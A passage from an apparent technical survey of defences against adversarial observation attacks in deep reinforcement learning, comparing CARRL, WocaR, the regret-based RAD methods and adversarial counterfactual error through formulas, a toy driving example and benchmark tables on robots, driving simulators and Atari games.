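Each component of the observation can lower the bound by at most its budget times the size of its weight. The components may have different budgets, including zero for anything the agent knows exactly. CARRL takes the action with the highest $\underline{Q}(o,a)$.

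It also produces a certificate, a limit on how much worse this action can be than the best action for the hidden true state:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \max_a \overline{Q}(o,a) - \underline{Q}(o, a_{\text{CARRL}}).$$

For the driver, with exact bounds, this is 10 − 6 = 4, which is what slow driving costs on a clear road.

The certificate applies to the network's action values, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct after training. Even correct values describe a future without attacks, because the agent learned them from true observations. Suppose the driver first comes to a junction, where the main road leads to the decision about speed and a side road gives a certain reward of 7.5. Both rewards arrive one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the ordinary action values are 7.2 for the main road and 6.75 for the side road. Nobody can disguise the junction, so CARRL takes the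 main road, then drives slowly and collects 5.4. Even the best policy can guarantee no more than 6.3 on the main road, so the side road was safer. Liang and colleagues object to one-step bounds in general because an action that looks safe now can lead to a state where later attacks do great damage.

### How CARRL performed

The first tests used cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) found that random noise lowered an ordinary agent's score from 199 to 141 and that CARRL raised it to 180. In the 2020 tests, an adversary with a budget of 0.075 lowered the score from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200 with its assumed budget set to 0.1.

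CARRL's results depended heavily on the budget the designer chose for it to assume. In the video game Pong, the adversary moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL did best when the assumed budget roughly matched the adversary's, and worse when the assumed budget was larger.

In a third task, a robot had to steer around another moving agent. Its reward was 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Larger assumed budgets reduced collisions under attack. Reward also rose until the assumed budget reached about 0.1, but fell sharply above about 0.2. In a trial with true observations and an assumed budget of 2.0, the robot ran away and never reached its goal.

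Everett and colleagues give two reasons for this behaviour. The lower bounds become loose as the budget grows, and a very cautious robot ends up in places that were rare in training, where its action values are unreliable. The loose bounds mattered little at budgets below 0.1, where a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time. CARRL took about 1.9 milliseconds per decision, and the plain network took 0.3.

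### WocaR: estimating future attacks without running them

WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) deals with the junction problem by estimating during training how much later attacks could cost. CARRL starts from an observation and considers the states that could lie behind it. WocaR starts from the true state, which the training program knows, and considers the actions that an adversary could induce there:

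$$A_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi) = \{\, \pi(\hat{s}) : \hat{s} \in N(s) \,\}.$$

A driver with the ordinary policy has the set {fast, slow} in both states, while a driver who always goes at medium speed has only {medium}.

Liang and colleagues use this set in a worst-case Bellman operator, a rule that turns one estimate of the action values into a better one:

$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{\text{wc}} Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[\min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

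This formula takes a minimum over the inducible actions where ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over all actions. When the operator is applied to two different estimates, the largest difference between them shrinks to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated application therefore converges to the same solution, $Q^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}$, from any starting estimate. Liang and colleagues proved that this is the exact value of taking action $a$ now and facing the worst adversary from the next step on. At the junction, with the ordinary policy, the main road is worth 0.9 × (½ × 6 + ½ × 0) = 2.7 and the side road is worth 6.75.

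A second network, the worst-case critic, learns these values alongside the policy:

1. The program computes certified bounds on the policy network's output at the next state. If the agent has a short list of actions, it keeps each action whose upper bound exceeds the lower bounds of all the others. If the actions are continuous, as in robot control, it keeps everything between the bounds.
2. It finds the kept action to which the critic gives the lowest value. For continuous actions this takes 50 steps of gradient descent, which accounts for about 18% of training time.
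3. It adds the discounted value of that action to the reward just received, and moves the critic's estimate for the current state and action towards the sum.

All the data come from unattacked experience. The critic tends to underestimate the worst-case value because the bounds can be loose, whereas training against an imperfect adversary tends to overestimate it.

The policy then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \kappa_{\text{wst}}\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\Big] + \kappa_{\text{reg}}\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[w(s) \max_{\hat{s} \in N(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)\Big],$$

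where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss. WocaR therefore trades worst-case value against ordinary return and is not a pure maximin method. In the PPO version, $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ rises from 0 to 0.8 during training on most of the robots.

The final term is the SA-PPO penalty for acting differently at similar observations, multiplied by a state importance weight:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

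The weight is high where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. In Pong, for example, it is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. For the driver, it is 9 on a clear road and 6 behind a close car.

This penalty matters because the critic's value $Q^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$ takes the present action as given and minimises only from the next state onward. The critic can steer the driver away from the main road, but nothing follows the decision about speed, so its values there are just the ordinary rewards. These favour fast on "far" and slow on "near", the policy that earns 3 under attack, and only the penalty discourages it. Liang and colleagues found that WocaR without the penalty still did better than the ATLA methods on Hopper, but in a 2026 retest by Andam and colleagues it did badly against learned attackers until they added the SA-PPO penalty.

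The importance weight does not solve the problem of the rare close car either, because always driving fast still incurs no penalty.

### How WocaR performed

Liang and colleagues tested each robot with random noise, MAD, Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD, and trained 100 adversaries for each of the last two. The table gives the average score with true observations, followed by the lowest average under any of the five attacks.

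| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
| WocaR-PPO | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 |

WocaR had the highest score under attack on all three robots, and on Hopper it needed 2 million steps and 2.3 hours. On Walker2d, the WocaR agent lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues thought the hopping might mean that the PA-ATLA agent had adapted to one particular attacker. Increasing the weight $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ raised the worst-case score and lowered the score with true observations.

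On Atari, WocaR-DQN had the highest score in all four games against PA-AD with a budget of 3/255. In RoadRunner it scored 8,239, compared with 5,516 for SA-DQN and 1,290 for RADIAL-DQN. It scored 44,156 without an attack, so the attack reduced its score by more than four fifths.

Belaire and colleagues had less success with WocaR on HalfCheetah. In their tests it scored 3,993 with true observations and 3,530 under MAD, compared with 6,032 and 5,850 in the original paper. Its robustness was similar, but its scores were much lower. Results on these tasks vary a great deal between training runs, which is why Liang and colleagues trained 30 agents per method and reported one with medium performance.

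### Worst-case training since 2025

Recent work mostly finds the worst case with less computation or extends it to new kinds of harm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) returns to alternating training but makes the alternation "virtual", within a method that learns from stored experience. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) aims to keep small drones apart when their satellite positions may be false. It replaces the search for the worst observation with a formula that treats the value function as linear near the true state. If the budget limits each component separately, the formula shifts every component to its limit in the direction that lowers the value. The approximation is good for small position errors, but its error can grow with the square of their size.

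*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies WocaR's operator to safety costs, such as collisions, which the agent must keep below a set limit. The operator takes the largest cost over the inducible actions instead of the smallest reward, but the paper's formula for training the cost network has a minimum there. The paper also lets the adversary's changes build up over time, with each change limited by its distance from the one before. Across four tasks, it reports safety costs up to 190 times lower than other methods and rewards up to 1.34 times higher. A ratio of 190 can come from dividing by a cost close to zero.

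### Is the worst case too cautious?

Belaire and colleagues call maximin objectives "extremely conservative", and their Atari tests of CARRL show this drawback most clearly. The attacked scores below were measured against an adversary that learned to minimise each agent's return.

| Agent | Pong, true | Pong, attacked | BankHeist, true | BankHeist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 21 | −20 | 1,350 | 680 |
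| CARRL | 13 | 11 | 849 | 830 |
| WocaR | 21 | 18.7 | 1,220 | 1,207 |

CARRL builds on DQN rather than PPO, but this hardly affects the comparison, since the undefended DQN agents of Liang and colleagues scored 21 in Pong and 1,308 in BankHeist. In BankHeist, CARRL lost 501 points without an attack and gained 150 under one, so it raises the average score only if more than 77% of games are attacked. In Pong the threshold is about 21%. WocaR lost far fewer points than CARRL without an attack and also scored higher under attack, so the criticism applies much more to CARRL's rule than to worst-case training in general.

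Venkatesh and colleagues found the same kind of over-caution in 2026 when they applied a worst-case rule to a set of possible states inferred from the agent's history. Yet using that rule at test time provided most of the robustness in their tests, and a pessimistic training target added less. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise during training, with attacks designed to leave the agent some reward to earn.

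The reply to the charge is that an average score is the wrong test where a single failure may kill someone. Everett and colleagues argue that learned controllers remain dangerous in such settings without formal guarantees. An adversary also chooses when to deceive, so the driver can infer little about what lies behind a suspicious view from how rare close cars are in ordinary traffic. The rewards in the collision tests also matter. A robot earned 1 for arriving, 0 for running away and −0.25 for colliding, so running away counted as a failure and a collision was only 0.25 worse. A designer who considered a collision a hundred times worse would have chosen a much larger assumed budget.

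This is a good argument for wanting a guarantee, but CARRL's guarantee holds only if its action values are correct, the attacker's real budget is no larger than the assumed one, and there are no attacks at later steps. On a simulated motorway, CARRL was not especially cautious, scoring 24.4 with true observations, almost the same as an ordinary DQN agent. It was also unsafe, scoring only 4.9 against Belaire and colleagues' learned adversary, which attacked at every step with a budget about a fifth larger than the one used in training.

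Maximising the worst case can also lead to poor choices when the guarantee holds. Suppose either view may hide black ice, on which stopping earns 1 and every other speed earns 0. The lowest rewards are now 0 for fast, medium and slow, and 1 for stopping, so the single-decision rule stops the car on every road. This gains 1 point on ice but gives up 9 on a clear road and 5 behind a close car. Rewards on ice are low whatever the driver does, and a rule based only on the lowest reward does not distinguish this unavoidable loss from one that a better choice of speed would have prevented.

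## Minimising regret: the RAD methods

In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how far it falls short of the best choice in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Unlike maximin, it does not count losses that no choice could have prevented. If either view may hide a clear road, a close car or black ice, the driver's regrets are as follows.

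| True state | Fast | Medium | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Near | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Black ice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Medium is the only speed whose regret never exceeds 1, so the rule selects it, whereas single-decision maximin stopped the car.

### Regret in partly known models

The statistician Leonard Savage described the rule in 1951. Regan and Boutilier (2012) remark in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that he suggested it without endorsing it. A standard objection is that an option nobody takes can change the ranking of the others. If we leave out the ice and give the driver an escape lane that earns 12 behind a close car and 0 on a clear road, the largest regret becomes 7 for medium, 6 for slow and 10 for the lane. The rule's choice changes from medium to slow, although the rewards for those two speeds have not changed.

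In planning, regret applies to whole policies. The designer of an uncertain Markov decision process knows only a set of possible models, each with its own rewards or transition probabilities. If $J_m(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under model $m$, its regret is

$$\text{reg}_m(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_m(\pi') - J_m(\pi),$$

and the planner looks for the policy whose largest regret over all the models is smallest. If that largest regret is 3, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 3, whichever model turns out to be true.

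Such policies are hard to compute. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that the problem is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Regan and Boutilier explain that the usual step-by-step methods do not apply because one set of rewards has to hold for the whole episode, but a method that handles each step separately lets the adversary change the rewards between steps.

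Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, replaced regret with a sum that can be minimised step by step if the uncertainties at different steps are independent. Their cumulative expected regret is

$$C^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\max_{a'} R(s,a') - R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[C^{\pi}(s')\right]\Big].$$

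This sum compares each action's reward with the highest immediate reward in the same state, so it leaves out the action's effect on later rewards. The researchers compared policies that minimised this sum with policies that minimised true regret. They found no correlation between the two sets of regret scores and could not explain why.

Later tests gave mixed results on how much this matters. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) showed that the sum can be higher or lower than true regret. On a stock control problem, minimising the sum still produced lower regret than the paper's approximate method for minimising regret directly. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) found that minimising the sum performed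 poorly in medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater navigation.

Rigter and colleagues also showed how to avoid the approximation. They replaced the difference in immediate reward with $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the long-run value lost by taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. Over an episode, these losses sum to the exact regret, because the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once.

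### The same policy with and without deception

Belaire and colleagues, who include Varakantham, brought regret to the problem of false observations but changed the comparison. For an observation $z$ and an adversary $\mu$, their regret is

$$\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z) = V^{\pi}(z) - V^{\pi,\mu}(z).$$

Both terms use the same policy, but $z$ is true in the first, while in the second $\mu$ produced it from some other state. Always stopping therefore has no regret, although its ordinary regret is 9 on a clear road and 5 behind a close car. The change does remove the objection about unused options, since an escape lane the driver never takes cannot affect either term.

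The aim is a policy that minimises $\max_{\mu} \delta^{\pi,\mu}(z_0)$ at the first observation $z_0$. Belaire and colleagues give three reasons why they could not train for this directly:

- The maximum covers every possible adversary, and there may be infinitely many. Training against a few kinds may leave the policy open to others.
- The objective lacks optimal substructure: the best policy for a whole episode need not contain the best policy for its later part. Q-learning relies on this property.
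- A policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, would require simulating a vast number of combinations of false observations.

Their substitute is Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret (CCER):

$$\delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z_t) = R(z_t, \pi(z_t)) - \min_{s \in N(z_t)} R(s, \pi(z_t)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z_{t+1}}\left[\delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z_{t+1})\right].$$

At each step, CCER adds the largest loss of immediate reward that a false observation could hide. The next observation $z_{t+1}$ follows from $z_t$ and the chosen action as if $z_t$ were the true state. The formula doesn't include an adversary. A policy that minimises CCER from the next step onwards is part of the policy that minimises it from the present step. "Contradictory" refers to the possibility that the best action for the observed state is wrong for the true one.

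When the driver sees "far", the CCER is 10 for fast, 4 for medium, and 0 for slow and stop. When the driver sees "near", it is 0 for every speed, because every speed earns at least as much reward on a clear road as behind a close car.

### What the robustness weight changes

Since slow and stop both have zero CCER, minimising it cannot tell them apart. Belaire and colleagues therefore combine it with ordinary value in a utility,

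$$U(z,\pi) = V^{\pi}(z) - \beta\, \delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z),$$

where $\beta$ is the robustness weight. The two parts are sums over the same trajectory, the one that the agent follows when every observation is true. Writing $a_t$ for $\pi(z_t)$, we have

$$V^{\pi}(z_0) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t R(z_t,a_t), \qquad \delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z_0) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \Big[R(z_t,a_t) - \min_{s \in N(z_t)} R(s,a_t)\Big],$$

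and therefore

$$U(z_0,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \Big[(1-\beta)\, R(z_t,a_t) + \beta \min_{s \in N(z_t)} R(s,a_t)\Big].$$

At $\beta = 1$ the ordinary reward drops out of the objective, leaving the discounted sum of the worst one-step rewards along the unattacked trajectory. This is a myopic form of maximin. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the objective mixes this sum with ordinary return. Above 1, the coefficient of the ordinary reward is negative, so a policy scores higher by collecting less reward when its observations are true. As $\beta$ grows, the objective approaches minimising CCER alone.

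When the driver sees "far", fast scores $10 - 10\beta$, medium $9 - 4\beta$, slow 6 and stopping 1. Fast is therefore best when $\beta$ is below 1/6, medium between 1/6 and 3/4, and slow above 3/4. When the driver sees "near", slow is best for every $\beta$. These choices do not depend on how often cars are close, so the utility never recommends driving fast towards a visible car, unlike an average over both states, which did so when the road was clear 95% of the time. The utility also never selects the policy of always driving at medium speed, which has the highest worst-case return, because when the driver sees "near", both the ordinary reward and the minimum are computed for a car that is near.

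The possibility of black ice shows what the approximation loses. If ice may be present under either view, a driver who sees "far" scores $10(1-\beta)$ for fast, $9(1-\beta)$ for medium, $6(1-\beta)$ for slow and 1 for stopping. Fast is now best for $\beta$ up to 0.9, and stopping is best above that. All three moving speeds have the same minimum because of the possible ice, so the penalty no longer reflects the danger of a close car. Ordinary minimax regret still selects medium.

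CCER accounts for effects further ahead than CARRL, which took the main road at the junction. At any weight above 0.1, CCER's utility is higher for the side road, which guarantees 7.5, because it includes the reward that the agent could lose to a false observation later on the main road.

However, CCER leaves out the adversary's effect on where the agent goes. Suppose a sign at a fork shows which branch is open, and the adversary can alter the sign. One step later, the open branch gives a reward of 8, the closed branch 0, and a detour 6. No choice gives a reward at the fork itself, so CCER adds nothing there. It then evaluates the branch shown on the sign as if the sign were true. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the sign scores 7.2 and the detour scores 5.4, whatever the weight on CCER, although an adversary can reduce the return from following the sign to 0. The regret of following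 the sign is 7.2 under Belaire and colleagues' original definition, but 0 under CCER.

### Three ways of training

RAD stands for regret-based adversarial defence. RAD-DRN, the version for short lists of actions, trains a "deep regret network" in the same way that DQN trains its action values, but the network predicts CCER and the agent takes the action with the lowest prediction:

1. The agent acts on an observation $z$, and the program records the immediate regret $R(z,a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s,a)$.
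2. It adds the discounted lowest regret that the network predicts for the next observation.
3. It moves the network's estimate for $(z,a)$ towards this total.

Belaire and colleagues expect such an agent to avoid situations where a small error would matter, for example by leaving more room around other vehicles. They also found that it could be too cautious when observations were true. They therefore train an ordinary DQN agent as well, then train a third network for 500 episodes to maximise the utility. At each step this network can choose only between the action with the highest ordinary value and the action with the lowest CCER.

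That restriction removes compromises. When the driver sees "far", fast has the highest value, and slow and stop tie for the lowest CCER. The driver can therefore never choose medium, even though it has the highest utility over a wide range of weights. Instead, the driver switches from fast to slow at a weight of 0.4 if the tie goes to slow, or from fast to stop at 0.9 if it goes to stop.

RAD-PPO adjusts action probabilities directly and also works for robots with continuous actions. It replaces PPO's advantage with

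$$A^{\text{CCER}}(z,a) = -\left[\delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z,a) - \delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z)\right],$$

which is positive for actions with less regret than the policy's average. If a driver who sees "far" chooses medium with probability 0.8 and fast and slow with 0.1 each, the average regret is 4.2. The advantages are 0.2 for medium, −5.8 for fast and 4.2 for slow, so training shifts probability mainly from fast to slow. The paper derives this gradient for CCER alone and does not give a weight for combining it with ordinary reward. On the simulated robots, Belaire and colleagues built RAD-PPO into WocaR's code without stating which of WocaR's loss terms they kept.

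RAD-CHT trains an agent against explicit adversaries using cognitive hierarchy theory, a model from economics in which each player assumes the others reason less deeply. At level 0, the agent and the adversary both act at random. At each later level, the agent minimises its regret against a weighted mixture of the earlier adversaries, and the new adversary minimises the return of a similar mixture of earlier agents. The weights follow a Poisson distribution. At level 3, for example, the adversaries from levels 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

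The regret in RAD-CHT uses the average reward over the states that these adversaries might be hiding, where CCER uses the minimum, so it can be negative. Against an adversary that shows either view at random, a driver who sees "near" and goes fast has a regret of 0 − 5 = −5, the lowest of any speed. Minimising this regret alone would therefore make the driver go fast on seeing a close car. Subtracting it from the ordinary reward with a weight of 1 works much better. This gives the expected reward under a belief that both states of the road are equally likely, which is 5 for fast, 7 for medium, 6 for slow and 1 for stopping, so the driver goes at medium speed whatever the view. Adversarial Counterfactual Error, a later objective by two of the same researchers, also averages over a belief.

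### Results on roads, robots and video games

Belaire and colleagues tested each agent over 500 episodes, with ten runs for each of 50 random seeds. In the driving tasks and Atari games, they trained a worst-case adversary against each agent. The adversary could shift the position of a nearby vehicle slightly or move the game image by several pixels. They also used projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks.

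The learned adversary was weaker than its name suggests. It trained for only 10,000 frames and could attack at every step during training, but in the tests it could attack only at every second step in the driving tasks and every fifth step in the Atari games. This restriction was meant to prevent complete failures, which would reveal little about the defences. It also gave each agent true observations between attacks, and so a chance to recover.

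The simulated motorway, highway-fast, rewards a car for staying in the fast lane without a collision. The average scores were as follows.

| Agent | True observations | Learned adversary | PGD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 24.9 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| PPO, no defence | 22.8 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| CARRL | 24.4 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
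| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

This is the strongest result for the RAD methods, since all three kept most of their score under both attacks and none of the earlier defences did. The results on the other driving tasks were less clear. Belaire and colleagues write that their methods beat the other defences in every driving environment, but at the roundabout CARRL scored 9.75 against the learned adversary and the best RAD method scored 9.33. At the intersection, RAD-DRN scored 10 both with true observations and against the learned adversary. RAD-CHT scored 4.5 in both cases, so it had almost no return gap, but an undefended PPO agent scored 9.3 with true observations.

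On the robots, the attacks were MAD with a budget of 0.15 and PGD with a budget of 5/255.

| Agent | Hopper, true | Hopper, MAD | Hopper, PGD | HalfCheetah, true | HalfCheetah, MAD | HalfCheetah, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 2,741 | 970 | 36 | 5,566 | 1,483 | −27 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 | 2,401 | 3,070 | 4,724 | 4,008 | 3,911 |
| WocaR | 3,136 | 1,510 | 2,647 | 3,993 | 3,530 | 3,475 |
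| RAD-PPO | 3,473 | 2,783 | 3,110 | 4,426 | 4,240 | 4,022 |
| RAD-CHT | 3,506 | 2,910 | 3,055 | 4,230 | 4,180 | 3,934 |

The RAD agents did best under MAD on both robots, and RAD-PPO did best under PGD. Some of the differences are small, such as 3,110 against 3,070 for RADIAL on Hopper. The ranking on HalfCheetah depends on which WocaR agent is used, because Liang and colleagues' own agent scored well above both RAD agents, with true observations and under MAD. Neither attack plans ahead, so these tests do not show how the robots would fare against SA-RL or PA-AD. The later paper on adversarial counterfactual error uses the scores as baselines.

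In the Atari games, RAD-PPO had the highest score against the learned adversary, although RAD-DRN equalled it in Freeway.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21 | 0 | 0 | 1,193 |
| RADIAL | 11 | 29 | 997 | 23,119 |
| WocaR | 18.7 | 19.8 | 1,207 | 25,570 |
| RAD-DRN | 14 | 30 | 1,170 | 29,090 |
| PPO, no defence | −20 | 4 | 680 | 18,309 |
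| RAD-PPO | 20.1 | 30 | 1,301 | 33,960 |

When observations were true, RAD-PPO scored almost as high as undefended PPO, with 1,340 against 1,350 in BankHeist and 42,805 against 42,970 in RoadRunner. The criticism of excessive caution therefore does not apply to it in these games.

Part of RAD-PPO's lead under attack comes from PPO. The RADIAL and WocaR agents in these Atari games build on DQN, and undefended PPO withstood the adversary much better than undefended DQN in BankHeist and RoadRunner. RAD-DRN is the fairer comparison with WocaR, and each won two of the four games. Belaire and colleagues did not test RAD-CHT on Atari because their hardware lacked the memory to hold the models for all its levels.

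### Changed actions and lost reward

A defence can make attacks fail more often, or make successful attacks less harmful. To separate these effects, Belaire and colleagues used the Strategically Timed Attack on highway-fast, which gives the agent false observations only when the choice of action seems to matter most. They counted an attempt as successful if it changed the agent's action.

| Agent | Attempts that changed the action | Score | Attempted attacks |
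|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 5% | 4.16 | 6 |
| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18 | 7 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.63 | 6 |
| RAD-DRN | 40% | 9.9 | 6 |
| RAD-CHT | 60% | 20.1 | 8 |

RADIAL had the fewest changed actions and the lowest score, while RAD-CHT had the most changed actions and the highest score. Belaire and colleagues conclude that penalising changed actions makes attacks rarer but no less damaging, and that minimising regret leads an agent to situations where a wrong action does little harm. This agrees with the example of the route past the bomb, where a very consistent policy is still dangerous.

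The table is weak evidence for that conclusion because it rests on six to eight attempted attacks per method. It is also hard to interpret. One success in six attempts would be 17%, so RADIAL's 5% success rate must be an average over several episodes. With six attempts per episode, at most 30% of its episodes could have included a changed action, and an attack that changes no action does no harm. The caption gives every method a score of about 22 without an attack, so RADIAL's average could not fall below about 15 unless the affected episodes had large negative scores. The reported score is 4.16, which may describe only episodes in which an attack succeeded. The caption's figure of 22 also conflicts with the 28.55 that RADIAL scored with true observations in the main results.

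Belaire and colleagues also varied the frequency and strength of this attack and of the Critical Point attack, which searches several steps ahead for the most damaging moments. They report that the RAD methods did best in all the domains and that the methods with consistency penalties failed more often as the attacks grew stronger.

### Rewards at states the agent did not visit

After an action, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns only the reward for the state it was in, but the minimum in CCER also requires the reward that the same action would have earned in every neighbouring state. A designer who wrote the reward as a formula can calculate these rewards, but an agent that learns only from experience has to estimate them. For RAD-PPO, Belaire and colleagues added a separate network to predict the minimum reward.

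They also replaced the full neighbourhood with ten sampled states, after trying 2, 5, 10 and 20 and finding ten sufficient without a noticeable loss of speed. The lowest reward in a sample cannot be lower than the true minimum, so sampling tends to underestimate regret. The error can be large when observations have many components. If the reward depended linearly and equally on all of them, and the ten states were uniformly random, the largest drop in reward among the samples would average about 27% of the largest possible drop for the 11 components of a Hopper observation, and about 1% for an image of 84 by 84 pixels.

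For images, it is also unclear what the reward at a neighbouring state means. A game frame with slightly different pixel values usually does not correspond to any other position in the game, so the game assigns it no reward. An estimate of that reward may measure how sensitive a network is to noise more than what the agent could lose. Belaire and colleagues trained with a budget of 3/255 and found that using 2/255 or 5/255 instead made little difference to performance. The method may be insensitive to this setting, or the sampled regret may contain little information about the neighbourhood.

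Sparse rewards cause a further difficulty. In Pong, the reward is zero whatever the agent does, except at the few steps when someone scores a point. If a false observation makes the agent miss the ball, the immediate regret is still zero because the point is lost later. RAD-DRN scored only 14 in Pong under either attack, compared with 18.7 and 20 for WocaR, whose critic estimates long-run losses. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say RAD-PPO did better because PPO is superior. CCER alone cannot explain RAD-PPO's result, since an agent that loses every point can have zero regret. Its score of 21 with true observations must therefore have come from ordinary reward, and minimising regret may have contributed little to its robustness in Pong.

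## Adversarial counterfactual error: definition, bound and surrogate

CCER penalises an action for the worst state that an observation could hide, however unlikely that state is. In *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) replaced this worst case with an average over the agent's belief about the true state, so that unlikely states count for less, and called the result adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE). The abstract of the revised paper, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2025), attributes the weaknesses of both consistency penalties and maximin methods to their failure to deal directly with the agent's uncertainty about the true state.

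### Value at face value and value under a belief

Let $s_o$ be the current observation, which is itself one of the possible states. $V(s_o)$ is the policy's value if this observation and all later ones are true:

$$V(s_o) = R(s_o, \pi(I)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'_o \sim T(\cdot \mid s_o, \pi(I))}\left[V(s'_o)\right].$$

Here $I$ is the history of observations and actions. An agent under attack may need this history, and the comparison must use the same policy with and without an attack.

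The second quantity, $U(b)$, is the policy's value under attack when its belief about the true state is $b$. Let $P^{\nu}(s_o \mid s)$ be the probability that the adversary $\nu$ shows $s_o$ in state $s$. After action $a$, the probability of observing $s'_o$ next is

$$P(s'_o \mid b, a) = \sum_{s'} P^{\nu}(s'_o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

and Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$, as in any POMDP.

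With $R(b,a)$ for the average of $R(s,a)$ over the belief, the value under attack is

$$U(b) = R(b, \pi(I)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'_o \sim P(\cdot \mid b, \pi(I))}\left[U(b')\right].$$

ACoE is $V(s_o) - U(b)$. This is the second comparison from the opening section, which holds the observation fixed and considers what the agent would have earned if the observation had been true. ACoE replaces the single hidden state in that comparison with a belief $b$.

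Suppose again that the adversary disguises half of all close cars and never alters the view of a clear road. A driver who sees "far" believes with probability 2/3 that the road is clear. Going fast has $V = 10$ and $U \approx 6.7$, so its ACoE is about 3.3. The ACoE is 1.3 for medium and zero for slow and stop. Under the ordinary policy, the driver sees "far" three quarters of the time and has no error at "near", so the ACoE averages 2.5. The attack lowers the policy's return from 8 to 6.5, a loss of 1.5. The average ACoE exceeds this loss by 1 because the adversary makes roads look clear more often than they are, and ACoE is measured relative to how the road looks.

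Combining ACoE with ordinary value gives

$$V(s_o) - \lambda\,[V(s_o) - U(b)] = (1-\lambda)\,V(s_o) + \lambda\, U(b).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, only the return under attack remains, which is the standard objective for a POMDP. With CCER, a weight of 1 instead left the sum of the worst one-step rewards. Above 1, the objective penalises the return the policy would earn if its observations were accurate, which can produce strange behaviour. For example, if the adversary shows either view at random, both road states are equally likely whatever the driver sees. At $\lambda = 2$, the best policy is then to drive slowly when the road looks clear and fast when a car looks close.

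The belief does solve the black ice problem, where CCER's penalty could not help choose among the moving speeds. Suppose that when the view is "far", the true state is a close car with probability 0.3 and ice with probability 0.1. The errors are then 4 for fast, 2.1 for medium, 0.6 for slow and 0 for stopping. Fast is best up to a weight of about 0.53 on the error, and medium is best from there up to 2.

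The disadvantage is that $U$ is the value against one adversary, so a policy with low ACoE against that adversary may have a large error against another. CCER covered every adversary within the budget.

### A surrogate that adds up over time

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham minimise a substitute for ACoE, Cumulative Adversarial Counterfactual Error (C-ACoE):

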